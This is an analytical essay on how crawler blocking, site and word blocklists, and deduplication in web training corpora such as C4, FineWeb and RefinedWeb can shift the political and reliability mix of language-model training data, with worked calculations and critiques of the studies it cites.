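A crawler has no subscription, so on many paywalled pages it gets only the headline and a few opening lines. C4's rule against pages with fewer than five sentences would then delete that text. Other paywalls send the whole article and hide it with a script, so the crawler may collect all of it. Outlets that sell subscriptions are often newspapers, so paywalls may well remove the same sort of text as crawler blocks do, but the studies below don't count paywalls.

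They also don't count terms of service, which can forbid scraping but are written in ordinary prose that crawlers don't read. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite an estimate by Shayne Longpre and colleagues that such terms restrict 45% of C4, while robots.txt restricts 5%.

### Blocking by political leaning

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets that MBFC has rated, and separately those of about 15,200 sites with audience scores. They used the 0.5 threshold on the audience scale to classify sites as hyperpartisan and called all others balanced.

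| | Block GPTBot | Remain open |
|---|---|---|
| MBFC, neutral | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| MBFC, left-leaning | 19.6% | 80.4% |
| MBFC, right-leaning | 4.1% | 95.9% |
| Audience, balanced | 18.5% | 81.5% |
| Audience, hyperpartisan left | 7.3% | 92.7% |
| Audience, hyperpartisan right | 7.0% | 93.0% |

If we treat blocking as a filter, we can calculate its relative survival from the last column. With MBFC's ratings it is 80.4/95.9 = 0.84, which favours the right. With audience scores it is 92.7/93.0, or almost exactly 1. On both scales the centre loses most, but a left-to-right ratio doesn't include the centre. An auditor who tracks only left and right could miss the largest effect of blocking, so the audit should report the share of political text from centrist outlets separately.

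These figures count outlets. The share of text lost may well be larger, because popular sites block more often (25.2% of the top thousand, against 13.4% of the top 100,000) and large outlets publish more.

The result also depends on how centre-left outlets are grouped. Many large American newspapers are rated centre-left, and a three-way split has to put them with either the left or the neutral outlets. Zhou, Proserpio and Goli (2026), in *LLMs as Gatekeepers*, kept five groups for 8,082 rated news sites, which they tracked monthly to December 2025. Least-biased and centre-left outlets made up 52% of their sample but 75% to 92% of the sites that blocked any given AI platform. These rates don't carry over to training data, because the study counted crawlers that fetch pages for AI search and users' questions and left out training crawlers such as GPTBot. To measure how blocking changed the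 average slant, they gave every site a fixed weight, its search traffic in 2022, and recomputed the average each month over the sites that had not yet blocked. Only blocking could then move the average, and it drifted to the right for ChatGPT and Perplexity. An auditor could apply this method to training data by tracking which sites block CCBot and weighting each outlet by its token count in an old snapshot.

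A much-quoted report by Dewey Square Group, a Washington public affairs firm, found a steeper gradient across 27 crawlers and 153 US news and political outlets. It puts the accessible share at less than 40% for centre-left outlets and nearly 80% for far-right ones. The median centre-left outlet blocks all seven of the crawlers that the firm considers most important, while the median conservative outlet blocks none of them. According to Pressing Issues' *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI*, PSG Consulting commissioned the report. PSG's founder is a campaign strategist, and its announcement of the report, *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026), calls for regulation.

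The result points in the same direction as the larger studies, but its size is hard to interpret. Centre-left sites explicitly block a named crawler in about 32% of cases, which would leave 68% open, so the "accessible" score must also subtract other restrictions, perhaps catch-all rules or partial limits. With 153 outlets spread over several political groups, a few newspaper chains that each use one robots.txt policy across their outlets could change a group's figure considerably. The Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counts are better to cite.

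### Blocking by reliability

Blocking varies more with an outlet's factual rating than with its politics. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample, 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those rated mixed and 3.7% of those rated low. *Selective Participation in the AI Data Commons* (Zhu, 2026) has the newest count, from July 2026. Among its 9,611 publishers, 47% of those rated high for factual reporting restricted at least one AI crawler, compared with 8% of those rated low.

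Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, traced how this came about. They used old robots.txt files from the Internet Archive to compare 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, again using MBFC's ratings. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler. That share rose to 50% by January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025. Among misinformation sites, it rose from 4.6% to 9.2%.

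Among reputable sites, blocking of GPTBot levelled off at about 52% in the spring of 2024, but blocking of CCBot kept rising, from 4.8% in September 2023 to 40.6% in May 2024 and 48.3% in May 2025. Only 3.1% of misinformation sites blocked CCBot in May 2025. The share of sites that did not block it was therefore about half as high for reputable news as for misinformation (51.7/96.9 = 0.53).

But robots.txt probably overstates the difference. The same team requested each site's homepage under an ordinary name and then under the names of two of Anthropic's crawlers, changing nothing else. Servers refused ClaudeBot at about the same rate on reputable sites (24.8%) and misinformation sites (25.6%), but they refused Anthropic-AI more often on reputable sites (18.0% versus 10.2%). Hardly any of the misinformation sites that refused both crawlers had disallowed them in robots.txt. The team didn't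 test CCBot, so the true gap for Common Crawl is unknown.

Zhu also found that high-factual outlets restricted training crawlers more often than search crawlers from the same company, by 18 percentage points, presumably because search engines send readers to their sites. The difference was 4 points at low-factual outlets. It narrowed after July 2024, when Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects many websites, introduced a one-click tool that blocks AI crawlers as a group. Some of the political pattern may therefore reflect which hosting services outlets use rather than their views about AI.

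Nearly all of this evidence is about English-language outlets, and blocking rates vary widely by country. In an earlier factsheet, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism found that 79% of the news sites it checked in the USA blocked OpenAI, but only 20% in Mexico and Poland. Legacy print titles were more likely to block than broadcasters or digital-born outlets. Where independent papers block crawlers and state media don't, the remaining text could favour the government. Waight, Yang and colleagues have studied this problem in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*.

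### The change in FineWeb

If centrist outlets withdraw, their share of new training text should fall. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked this by comparing a 2020 FineWeb release with one from 2025. The combined partisan share rose on both scales, as the previous section reported. By MBFC's ratings, the hyperpartisan right's share rose from 19.3% to 24.8% and the hyperpartisan left's from 18.9% to 22.4%, so the left-to-right ratio fell from 0.98 to 0.90. The share of text from outlets with a high factual rating fell from 0.46% to 0.26%.

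The paper doesn't give the denominators. Hyperpartisan outlets almost certainly didn't write 38% of FineWeb, so those percentages are probably shares of the text from rated outlets. The 0.46% figure looks like a share of the whole corpus.

Readers should also be careful about which of the paper's results they quote, because its two sets of numbers can't describe the same data. The body compares the two releases and, with audience scores, finds that the hyperpartisan share of the text rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. The discussion compares the periods before and after 2023, and reports rises of 54.6% for hyperpartisan left sites and 43.5% for hyperpartisan right ones, and a fall of 11.3% for balanced sites. If these three groups make up the whole, the changes can offset each other only if hyperpartisan sites began with between 17% and 21% of the text, not 27.7%.

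The comparisons also differ on whether the left or the right gained. With MBFC's ratings, the left-to-right ratio fell by about 8% between the two releases, but in the before-and-after-2023 comparison it rose by about 8% (1.546/1.435 = 1.08). Although every version shows a loss of the centre, an auditor shouldn't use this paper to claim a shift towards the left or the right.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti infer no cause. The timing is consistent with blocking as an explanation, since balanced and skewed sites blocked CCBot at almost the same rate in September 2022 (2.6% and 3.0%). A rough calculation also gives it some support. Removing 18.5% of the balanced text and 7% of the hyperpartisan text from the 2020 release would raise the hyperpartisan share from 27.7% to 30.4%, close to the measured 31.0%. But the same calculation with MBFC's categories, treating everything that isn't hyperpartisan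 as neutral, predicts 56%, while the measured share was 47.2%. By those categories, blocking at the rates for GPTBot would have changed FineWeb more than it actually changed.

Between 2020 and 2025, sites also opened and closed, some moved politically while their label stayed the same, and the crawl's own selection may have changed. A more convincing test would follow individual sites. If blocking is responsible, an outlet's text should disappear from the snapshots soon after its robots.txt excludes CCBot, while similar outlets that never blocked it should keep their share.

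### Old snapshots and retroactive opt-outs

Common Crawl applies robots.txt when it crawls a site. An outlet that blocked CCBot in late 2023 is missing from later snapshots, but its earlier articles stay in the archive, and corpora such as FineWeb draw on snapshots going back more than a decade. Blocking therefore affects a whole corpus much less than it affects the newest snapshot.

If a corpus contains equal amounts of text from each of ten years, and outlets blocked crawlers at Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's rates only in the last two, neutral outlets would lose 58% of their text from those two years, or 11.6% of their text overall.

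| | Newest part only | All ten parts | All ten, opt-outs applied to the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left against right | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Neutral against right | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.44 |

The last column describes a corpus whose builders apply current robots.txt files to older pages. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss language model, gives an example. Its team fetched robots.txt files in January 2025 and removed the text of any site that objected by then, from crawls as far back as 2013. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) keeps the rule and also excludes paywalled sources. This respects publishers' wishes better than the usual practice does, but it probably also removes more centrist text. I know of no way to settle the conflict between respecting publishers and keeping that text without deciding how much each goal matters.

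The amount of text a retroactive rule removes depends on the corpus. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) applied the January 2025 files to FineWeb-Edu, which removed 8% of its tokens. The share of news articles fell and that of personal blogs rose, but the overall mix of topics and formats barely changed. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 in the same corpus came from sites that blocked CCBot by August 2025. They sampled only from the million most visited sites, which may explain much of the difference, because popular sites are more likely to block crawlers.

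The default for sites without a readable robots.txt matters even more. The Apertus team treats these sites as open. The opposite rule, which the team considered for an image collection, would have admitted only sites in its robots.txt database and discarded about 96% of the collection. The rule it uses for text removes about 2%. An audit of an opt-out corpus should therefore state the default as well as the date of the robots.txt files.

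### Reprints, evasion and licences

When an outlet blocks crawlers from its site, copies of its articles can remain on other sites. Fan and colleagues searched FineWeb-Edu for runs of 50 tokens that also appear in pages from the New York Times site. They found a match in 0.354% of documents before applying the opt-outs and 0.267% afterwards, so about three quarters of the overlap remained. Many of the examples they read were republished articles. If the Ohio newspaper blocks CCBot, its rent story can still enter the corpus through a site that reprinted it. A count by web address would credit the story to that site and overstate how much of the newspaper's reporting is missing from the corpus.

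Fan and colleagues then removed all text from 1,158 news publishers, eliminating about another 4% of tokens. Scores on general-knowledge benchmarks hardly changed. The researchers didn't test for political effects, but the result means that a developer who checks only these benchmarks wouldn't notice if most professional news disappeared from the training data.

Compliance with robots.txt also varies. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies from 2025 in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file. But *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for paid crawling, cites Cloudflare's finding that Perplexity, an AI search company, used undeclared crawlers to fetch pages from sites that had excluded its declared crawler. Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a trade association wrote to Common Crawl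 on behalf of 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, and urged it to honour their requests to remove content it had already stored.

Blocks can also be temporary. Zhao and Berman (2026), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that about 75% of top publishers had blocked AI crawlers at some point from mid-2023, and that visits to large publishers fell by about 7% in the six weeks after blocking. Some publishers lifted their blocks in 2024. An audit therefore needs the robots.txt file from the date of each snapshot, since the current file may differ.

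Licensing restores access to some blocked text, but only for the company that pays. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde admitted OpenAI's crawlers while excluding others. That list includes both conservative and liberal papers. PSG Consulting counts about a dozen major public agreements, covering more than 50 publications across the political spectrum. It argues that these agreements don't restore the balance, because conservative text often enters through both crawling and licensing, while blocked centre-left text enters only through licensing. This is plausible as a count of routes, but that count is a weak guide to the amount of text, since one licensed archive could hold far more articles than a crawler would sample from an open site.

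Small outlets mostly can't license their text to AI developers. They lack the bargaining power, as the Open Markets Institute's *Joint White Paper Plots Sustainable Path for AI, Cloudflare, and the Future* points out. A local paper that blocks crawlers may therefore drop out of the training data, while a national paper that blocks them gets paid and stays in. The net effect on commercial models is unknown because developers rarely publish how much licensed text they use or how often they repeat it. Open corpora made from Common Crawl have no licensed text to offset the blocks, so the blocking figures apply to them more directly than to the models most people use.

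## Lists of allowed sites, blocked sites and blocked words

After the crawl, many dataset builders check pages against lists. An allowlist admits only named sites or pages, a blocklist of sites excludes named ones, and a blocklist of words excludes any page that contains a listed word. Lists take little computing power to apply, and anyone can read them, which isn't true of a learned filter. But people chose the entries, often for another purpose, such as keeping pornography off school computers.

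### Allowlists

The team that made C4 also made a news-only version, keeping only pages from the sites in RealNews, a dataset that Rowan Zellers and colleagues built in 2019 to study machine-written fake news. RealNews covers about 5,000 domains indexed by Google News. The news-only C4 is less than a twentieth the size of the full corpus, yet models trained on it matched or slightly beat models trained on full C4 in several tests.

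A list like this keeps out spam, pornography and most fabricated news in one step. But the corpus inherits Google's choice of outlets, which neither team scored for political leaning. The list also changes the genre of the political text. If the Ohio newspaper is on it, the corpus keeps the rent story but loses the web pages of the tenants' union and the landlords' association, which contain the most open arguments for and against a cap.

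OpenAI built WebText, the training text of its 2019 model GPT-2, from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes, on the theory that somebody had found those pages worth reading. OpenAI never released WebText, so Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, analysed an open replica, OpenWebText. Its largest sources are the BBC and the Guardian (1.5% of documents each), the Washington Post (1.2%) and the New York Times (1.1%). The rest of the top ten are Reuters, HuffPost, CNN, the Canadian broadcaster CBC, the Daily Mail and go.com, which hosts ABC News and ESPN. Of the 311,000 domains, 1% supply 75% of the documents.

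Reddit's users were not a cross-section of the public. In 2016, 43% identified as liberal and 19% as conservative, according to figures that Gururangan and colleagues cite, and 71% were male. These figures alone don't show that liberal users' votes tilted OpenWebText, because big outlets with open archives dominated both that corpus and C4, which involved no votes. C4's five largest news sites are the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, the Guardian, Forbes and HuffPost. To isolate the effect of the votes, an auditor would have to compare each outlet's share of OpenWebText with its share of the crawl from the same years.

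In principle, a vote threshold can turn a moderate imbalance among voters into a larger one among pages. Suppose that an article's upvotes follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with an average of m. The chance of at least three upvotes is then

1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

Suppose also that left-leaning articles average 4.3 upvotes and right-leaning ones 1.9, in proportion to the 43% and 19% above. Then 80% of left-leaning articles pass and 30% of right-leaning ones do, a relative survival of 2.7. For obscure articles, with averages of 0.43 and 0.19, relative survival is almost 10. For popular articles, with averages of 43 and 19, nearly all pass, so relative survival is about 1. If the rule tilted WebText, it probably did so mostly through less popular articles rather than through the famous outlets at the top of the list.

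The example assumes that people upvote only what they agree with and that every article meets the same audience. But Reddit is divided into forums, and voters in a conservative forum are likely to agree with a conservative article posted there. In 2020, Samuel Gehman and colleagues found that OpenWebText included documents shared on r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. The size of the tilt is therefore unclear. It matters beyond GPT-2 because a successor dataset, WebText2, made up 22% of GPT-3's training mix, and developers have since used OpenWebText to train quality classifiers, which a later section covers.

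### Blocklists of sites

Pipeline descriptions mention UT1 more often than any other blocklist. It is a collection of themed lists that Fabrice Prigent maintains at a university in Toulouse. Its usual purpose is to control internet access in schools, as Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022) explain in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*. People and web robots add entries, and Prigent updates the lists two or three times a week.

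Several of the themes in Université Toulouse Capitole's *UT1 Blacklists* (2017) are relevant to politics. The lists include 4,574 press sites, 1,485 blogs, 1,085 fake-news sites and 225 forums, compared with 4.6 million adult sites. Some of the lists aren't meant for blocking. One contains 20 sex-education sites that filters can mistake for pornography. Another contains 2,904 educational sites and, according to Prigent (2020), is an allowlist for French libraries.

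A builder who loaded every UT1 list would remove thousands of news sites and the library's recommended reading, as well as pornography. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline that rejects any domain listed in at least one category, whatever its pages contain. In a test on part of a 2025 snapshot, this rule removed 0.26% of tokens, so the pipeline probably didn't load the press list. An audit should still name the categories used, because "filtered with UT1" could describe very different corpora.

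Penedo and colleagues did name the ten categories of site they blocked for RefinedWeb: adult, mixed adult, phishing, dating, two kinds of gambling, file hosting, chat, sites connected with denial-of-service attacks, and "agressif". Adult sites account for 99% of the 4.6 million domains. Press, blogs and fake news are not among the categories. The only one with obvious political content is "agressif", which has 390 domains. They describe it as hate and racism, while Prigent describes it as aggressive sites, such as xenophobic ones. Blocking it probably removes some far-right text, but how much depends on the size of those sites, which can't be determined from the number of domains.

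Mistakes in the list may matter more than its categories. The RefinedWeb team tested the list on 832 million pages, of which 6.04 million (0.73%) matched. They checked every address on the list that had matched more than 4,000 times and found fewer than 100 harmless domains, including pop-culture news sites, which accounted for a significant share of the removed pages. The team unblocked them, but a harmless site with 3,000 pages would have fallen below the cut-off for inspection. A small political magazine listed by mistake would be missing from RefinedWeb without anyone having noticed.

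The team's score for page addresses has three levels of severity. Some strings, such as "groupsex", lead to rejection wherever they occur. Others, such as "porn" and "orgy", do so only as whole words. Softer words, such as "sex", "webcam" and "escort", lead to rejection only if two of them appear. The last rule protects much political reporting, since an address ending in "same-sex-marriage-vote" contains only one of these words. But a news report whose address ends in "senate-passes-porn-age-check-bill" would fail the second rule, as would editorials for and against the bill. In *FLUX*, three similar address rules together removed only about 0.08% of tokens, although such rules could remove much of the coverage of a narrow issue such as age checks.

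Rules that block a whole site because of a few of its pages are riskier. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) adds to the UT1 blocklist every host where the share of pages containing a banned expression is above 0.005, presumably meaning half a percent. A newspaper with 1,000 articles would lose all of them if six contained such an expression, perhaps in reports of criminal trials. The paper acknowledges that its list includes many harmless sites because the team cared more about catching harmful ones.

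RefinedWeb leaves out Wikipedia, Reddit and a large archive of US court opinions because its team expected users to add such sources separately, not because the sites are harmful. An auditor who counts political text in RefinedWeb alone will miss any that developers add. OSCAR 22.01 is easier to audit. Abadji and colleagues used the UT1 blocklist to label its adult pages and left the deletion to users, so anyone can check what the list would remove.

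### Partisan and state outlets in C4

C4's builders blocked certain words but no specific sites, so the corpus gives some idea of which outlets remain when a filter has no site blocklist. The Washington Post (2023) merged the mobile and language versions of C4's websites, which left about 15.1 million domains, and ranked them by number of tokens.

| Site | Rank in C4 |
|---|---|
| New York Times | 4 |
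| Guardian | 7 |
| HuffPost | 9 |
| Washington Post | 11 |
| RT (Russian state-backed) | 65 |
| Breitbart (far right) | 159 |
| VDARE (anti-immigration) | 993 |
| Stormfront (white supremacist) | 27,505 |
| 4chan (anonymous message board) | 4,339,889 |

The best argument for blocking some sites by name is that RT supplied more text than all but 64 websites, and a model in training has no label to distinguish its reports from those of Reuters. Word filters miss most propaganda and fabricated news because it is written in clean language. The difficulty is deciding which sites to block. RT is a fairly easy case, but Breitbart publishes conservative opinion and political news as well as unreliable reports, and blocking it removes all three.

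The Post ranked sites in C4 but not in the unfiltered crawl, so the ranks don't show what the filters did. They are also a poor guide to how much text each site contributed, because a few sites near the top can hold far more text than the next hundred. The snapshot dates from April 2019, years before newspapers began to exclude AI crawlers, so the first four outlets would probably rank lower in a corpus made from recent snapshots.

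Site categories can also mislead. The ten largest sites in the Post's business category include globalresearch.ca, a Canadian site known for conspiracy theories about world politics, so an auditor who looked only at sites labelled as news would miss it.

### Wikipedia's list of sources

English Wikipedia's editors keep a public list of sources whose reliability they have debated repeatedly. They class each as generally reliable, generally unreliable, or somewhere between. The worst are "deprecated", which means editors should not normally cite them and the software warns anyone who tries. The Daily Mail became the first major newspaper on the deprecated list in 2017, after editors accused it of sensationalism and fabrication. Breitbart, Newsmax and the Epoch Times are also deprecated, as are RT and the left-wing outlets Occupy Democrats and the Grayzone. Editors class Fox News as generally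 unreliable on politics, and the New York Times, the Guardian and the Wall Street Journal as generally reliable.

More of the deprecated partisan outlets are on the right than on the left. This is bias only if right-leaning outlets are treated worse than left-leaning ones with the same record for accuracy. In 2022, Puyu Yang and Giovanni Colavizza studied the news sources that Wikipedia cites and found a moderate liberal lean, which remained after they controlled for the outlets' factual reliability. This is some evidence that accuracy doesn't explain all of the lean, but the study covers citations as a whole, which editors mostly choose without consulting the list.

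Wikipedia's list of deprecated sources affects training data indirectly and deletes nothing from a crawl. The Daily Mail was the ninth-largest source in OpenWebText, with about 58,000 documents, while Wikipedia's editors were removing it from articles. Builders include Wikipedia in most corpora and often repeat it, and its articles summarize what their sources reported. A story that only a deprecated paper covers, or a framing of the rent debate that only its columnists use, should rarely appear in those articles. Wikipedia's direct share of the text is small, about 3% of GPT-3's mix. The list may have a larger effect where builders train a quality classifier to recognize good writing from the pages that Wikipedia cites, because the classifier then scores the entire crawl.

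Such a list is also quite useful. Volunteers have debated these sources in public for years, and anyone can read their reasons. Few dataset builders could produce a better list of fabricated news sites themselves.

### Blocked words

The word list used to filter C4 has 402 English terms and one emoji. According to Dodge and colleagues, its original purpose was to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words. It suits that job because little is lost when a suggestion is left out, but in C4 a match removes the entire page.

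A longer page is more likely to contain a listed word. If listed words appear once in every 10,000 words on average, a 500-word news item has a 5% chance of containing one, and a 5,000-word court judgment has a 39% chance. Investigative reports, judgments and parliamentary debates are all long, and they quote people who may use listed words.

To find out what the list removed, Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others consisted of medical, scientific, legal and political text.

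They next asked which identities the deleted pages mentioned. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, compares how often a mention and a deletion occur together with how often they would by chance. If the list deletes 8% of all pages but 24% of pages with a certain word, that word's value is log(24/8), or log 3. Of the 22 groups of identity terms they tested, those for sexual orientation had the highest values. When they read a sample of 50 deleted documents, 22% of those that mentioned "lesbian" and 36% of those that mentioned "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several discussed same-sex marriage or relationships. With so small a sample, either figure could be off by ten points or more. The figures also suggest that most of the deleted pages with these words were sexual or offensive, which people who quote the study tend to leave out.

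The list also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in white-aligned English. A model trained on tweets and census data assigned these labels, so they describe the language of a page, not its author. Only 0.07% of C4's 365 million documents are in African American English, so the list must have removed about 185,000 such documents, out of 30 million removed in all. Even if all of them leaned left, removing them could hardly change the left-to-right ratio of the whole corpus. Removing 42% of the documents in African American English is still a serious loss to the range of voices in the corpus.

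*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, June 2026) tested four filters on sentences from a 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl. The filters were C4's word list, a list of slurs, and two classifiers for toxic or abusive language. Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters had flagged.

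That figure isn't an error rate for the filters on ordinary web text. Stranisci and colleagues chose the 500 sentences to include many on which the automated systems disagreed, which are presumably the hard cases, and drew them all from a pool selected for mentions of gender or regional origin. The students also judged sentences in isolation, while a pipeline usually deletes whole documents, and a harmless sentence can appear on a pornographic page. The students agreed with each other 85% of the time, with a moderate kappa of 0.46. The result is good evidence that the filters flag a lot of harmless text about people, but not that nine tenths of all deletions are mistakes.

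Among sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, C4's word list flagged 76.8% of those that mention transgender people and 48.5% of those that mention cisgender people (people who aren't transgender). The rates were 61.4% for sentences that mention women and 47.3% for those that mention men. These percentages don't measure what share of all sentences about each group the list would delete, because they leave out the sentences that no filter flagged.

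### Debates on gender and sexuality

Neither study measured party leaning. Dodge and colleagues counted topics, identity terms and dialects, and Stranisci and colleagues leave political belief to future work. The words "gay", "transgender" and "Black" don't show that a text leans left, because opponents of same-sex marriage, for example, also mention it.

A corpus filtered with C4's list contains less of these debates, from both sides, than the web does. The filter may also remove more of one side than the other, though it is hard to guess which. The list includes the word "sex". If the program treats a hyphen as the end of a word, the phrase "same-sex marriage" is enough to delete a page, while "marriage equality", a supporter's phrase, and "traditional marriage", an opponent's, are not. In the debate over transgender rights, writers who want to restrict access to women's sports or changing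 rooms often write about "biological sex" and "single-sex spaces", while their opponents often prefer "gender identity". Suppose that 50% of the pages on the first side contain the word and 30% on the second. The filter then keeps 50% of the first side's pages and 70% of the second's, so the relative survival of the second side is 1.4, even though whoever wrote the list had no view on the debate. But sex-education sites and gay community forums use many of the listed words, and removing them would tilt the corpus in the other direction.

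An auditor could test with fairly little work whether the blocked-word filter removes more pages from one political side, because C4 exists with and without the filter. The auditor could search the unfiltered version for pages on same-sex marriage and on transgender athletes, label each page's stance, and count how many pages of each stance remain in the filtered version. Repeating the count with "sex" taken off the list would show how much of any difference comes from that word.

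Word lists don't appear to target political opinion as such. In the 2026 audit, all four filters passed a sentence accusing the Democrats of using asylum to bring in foreigners as voters. All three guardrail models, which normally screen a chatbot's prompts and answers, flagged it. In 54 cases, the students gave the loss of a political viewpoint as a reason for keeping text. One of the guardrails, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, has a category for politically sensitive topics, which accounted for 22.8% of its flags on sentences that every filter had passed. A builder who replaced a crude word list with a model of this kind might recover the medical pages but lose political ones.

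A word list can also be used to choose pages for closer inspection. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a pipeline that removes text about biological weapons from training data. About 92% of documents contain too few listed terms to be flagged and are kept. A classifier checks the rest before anything is deleted. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. Under the same method, a page on same-sex marriage containing listed words would go to a classifier, and whether it was kept would depend on the classifier's training examples.

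## Deduplication and syndicated news

Deduplication removes text because another copy exists, whatever the text is about, and it removes far more than filtering by a preset list does. It cut the web pool behind *Olmo 3* by 75%, from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. It especially affects news because agencies sell the same report to many papers and chains share articles among their titles. How a program finds copies, and which one it keeps, therefore affects how much weight each outlet's text gets.

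### Exact copies and repeated passages

The simplest method computes a hash, a short number derived from the text, for each document. Identical texts always get the same hash, so a program can find exact copies without comparing documents in pairs. In the Olmo 3 pool, this step alone removed 67% of documents. *RefinedGAW* (2026), which describes a German academic web corpus, reports that 786 million extracted documents contained 111 million different texts. Many exact copies come from repeat visits to the same page. A reprint is harder to find this way because a single different character, such as one in another newspaper's footer, produces a different hash.

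A deduplication program can use a suffix array to find repeated passages in documents that otherwise differ. The program joins the corpus into one string and sorts every position alphabetically by the text that follows it. Passages that begin with the same words end up next to each other in the sorted list, so the program only has to compare neighbours. If 30 articles quote a governor's statement on a rent bill, the 30 positions where the statement begins are next to each other in the list.

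The builder then decides how long a repeated passage must be to count as a duplicate and what to do with it. For RefinedWeb, Penedo and colleagues looked for runs of at least 50 tokens, or roughly 40 English words. They tried cutting the runs out, leaving them in but not training the model to predict them, and dropping any document if they made up too much of it. The Olmo 3 team set the minimum at 500 bytes, or about 80 words, and removed 14% of the remaining text. Their method keeps at least one occurrence of each passage, which they say earlier suffix-array methods did not.

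These settings could affect how much political quotation stays in the training data. A 60-word statement by the governor is long enough for the RefinedWeb rule to cut but too short for the Olmo 3 rule. If a program cuts the statement, the articles keep the reporters' own words and any quotation that only one of them used. Politicians whose statements many outlets print in full would then lose more of their own words than politicians whom few outlets quote. How often this happens is unknown.

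### MinHash and a wire story

MinHash, the usual method for near-copies, estimates a quantity called Jaccard similarity. The program first cuts each document into overlapping sequences of words, five at a time in FineWeb. "The senate passed the rent bill" contains two such sequences, one starting at "the" and one at "senate". If A and B are the sets of sequences in two documents, their similarity is

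s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity of two sets of sequences is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two combined. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common.

Billions of documents form too many pairs to compare directly, so the program makes a short fingerprint of each document. A hash function turns every sequence in a document into an effectively random number, and the program records the smallest. Every distinct sequence across two documents is equally likely to produce the smallest number, so the probability that their minimums match is s, the fraction of those sequences that appear in both. The program repeats this with many hash functions, and the fraction of minimums that match gives an estimate of s.

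The program then divides the recorded numbers into b bands of r numbers each, and treats two documents as duplicates if all r numbers agree in at least one band. A given band agrees with probability s^r, so all b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance of catching a pair is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Penedo and colleagues used 112 hash functions for FineWeb, split into 14 bands of 8. They report that two documents with a similarity of 0.7 have a 56% chance of being matched, rising to 77% at 0.75, 92% at 0.8 and 98.8% at 0.85. The formula gives the same four figures.

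Suppose a news agency sends out a 400-word report on the rent bill. The report contains 396 five-word sequences. The Ohio newspaper prints all of it and adds 150 words at the end about a local nurse whose rent has risen. Its version has 546 sequences, of which 396 are shared, so s = 396/546 = 0.73. A second paper prints only the first 200 words. All 196 of its sequences are in the original, so s = 196/396 = 0.49. A third keeps the full length but changes one word in every twenty. Each changed word breaks the five sequences that contain it, which leaves 296 shared sequences out of 496 different ones across the two versions, so s = 296/496 = 0.60.

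| Version compared with the agency's text | s | Caught with FineWeb's settings | Caught with RefinedWeb's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words added | 0.73 | 67% | 52% |
| One word in twenty changed | 0.60 | 20% | 1.5% |
| Cut to 200 words | 0.49 | 5% | under 0.1% |

RefinedWeb uses 450 bands of 20, which gives a sharper cutoff. This setting catches over 99% of pairs at a similarity of 0.8 but few of the looser copies that newspaper editing produces. A suffix array would catch the 200-word version, since all its text matches word for word, but would miss the version with scattered changes, which has no unchanged run longer than 19 words. Changing a few words in each sentence would therefore be more likely to get a text past both tests than cutting it in half.

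Matching pairs then form clusters. In FineWeb, if two versions of a story both match a third, all three go into one cluster, even if the first two don't match each other. When a story has many slightly different versions, they are therefore more likely to end up in one cluster than the table suggests. Identical copies don't increase this likelihood, because they all have the same fingerprint. The Olmo 3 team also checked the actual similarity within each cluster, which guards against chains of loosely related documents.

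### Which copy survives

The FineWeb program keeps one document at random from each cluster of duplicates. Suppose that 40 papers in a chain each publish the same 1,000 articles plus 100 of their own, while an independent paper publishes 1,100 articles that nobody else carries. If deduplication catches every copy, the chain falls from 44,000 documents to 5,000, with at least one copy of every story kept. Each chain paper keeps about 125 documents on average. The independent paper keeps all 1,100, almost nine times as many, although it started with the same number as each chain paper.

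Counting articles by web address would understate the amount of reporting from the chain's papers, as it would with reprints of a newspaper that blocks crawlers. If the sister papers have different slant ratings, the random choice of which copy to keep also determines which rating the text receives.

The surviving version may lack whatever the local paper added. Suppose four papers print the agency's rent story unchanged and the Ohio paper prints it with the paragraphs about the nurse. The program has a 67% chance of putting the Ohio version in the same cluster as the others and, if it does, a four in five chance of keeping one of the others instead. The corpus therefore loses the paragraphs about the nurse about 54% of the time. Those paragraphs presented high rents as the problem, so deduplication can change how an issue is framed while keeping the news itself.

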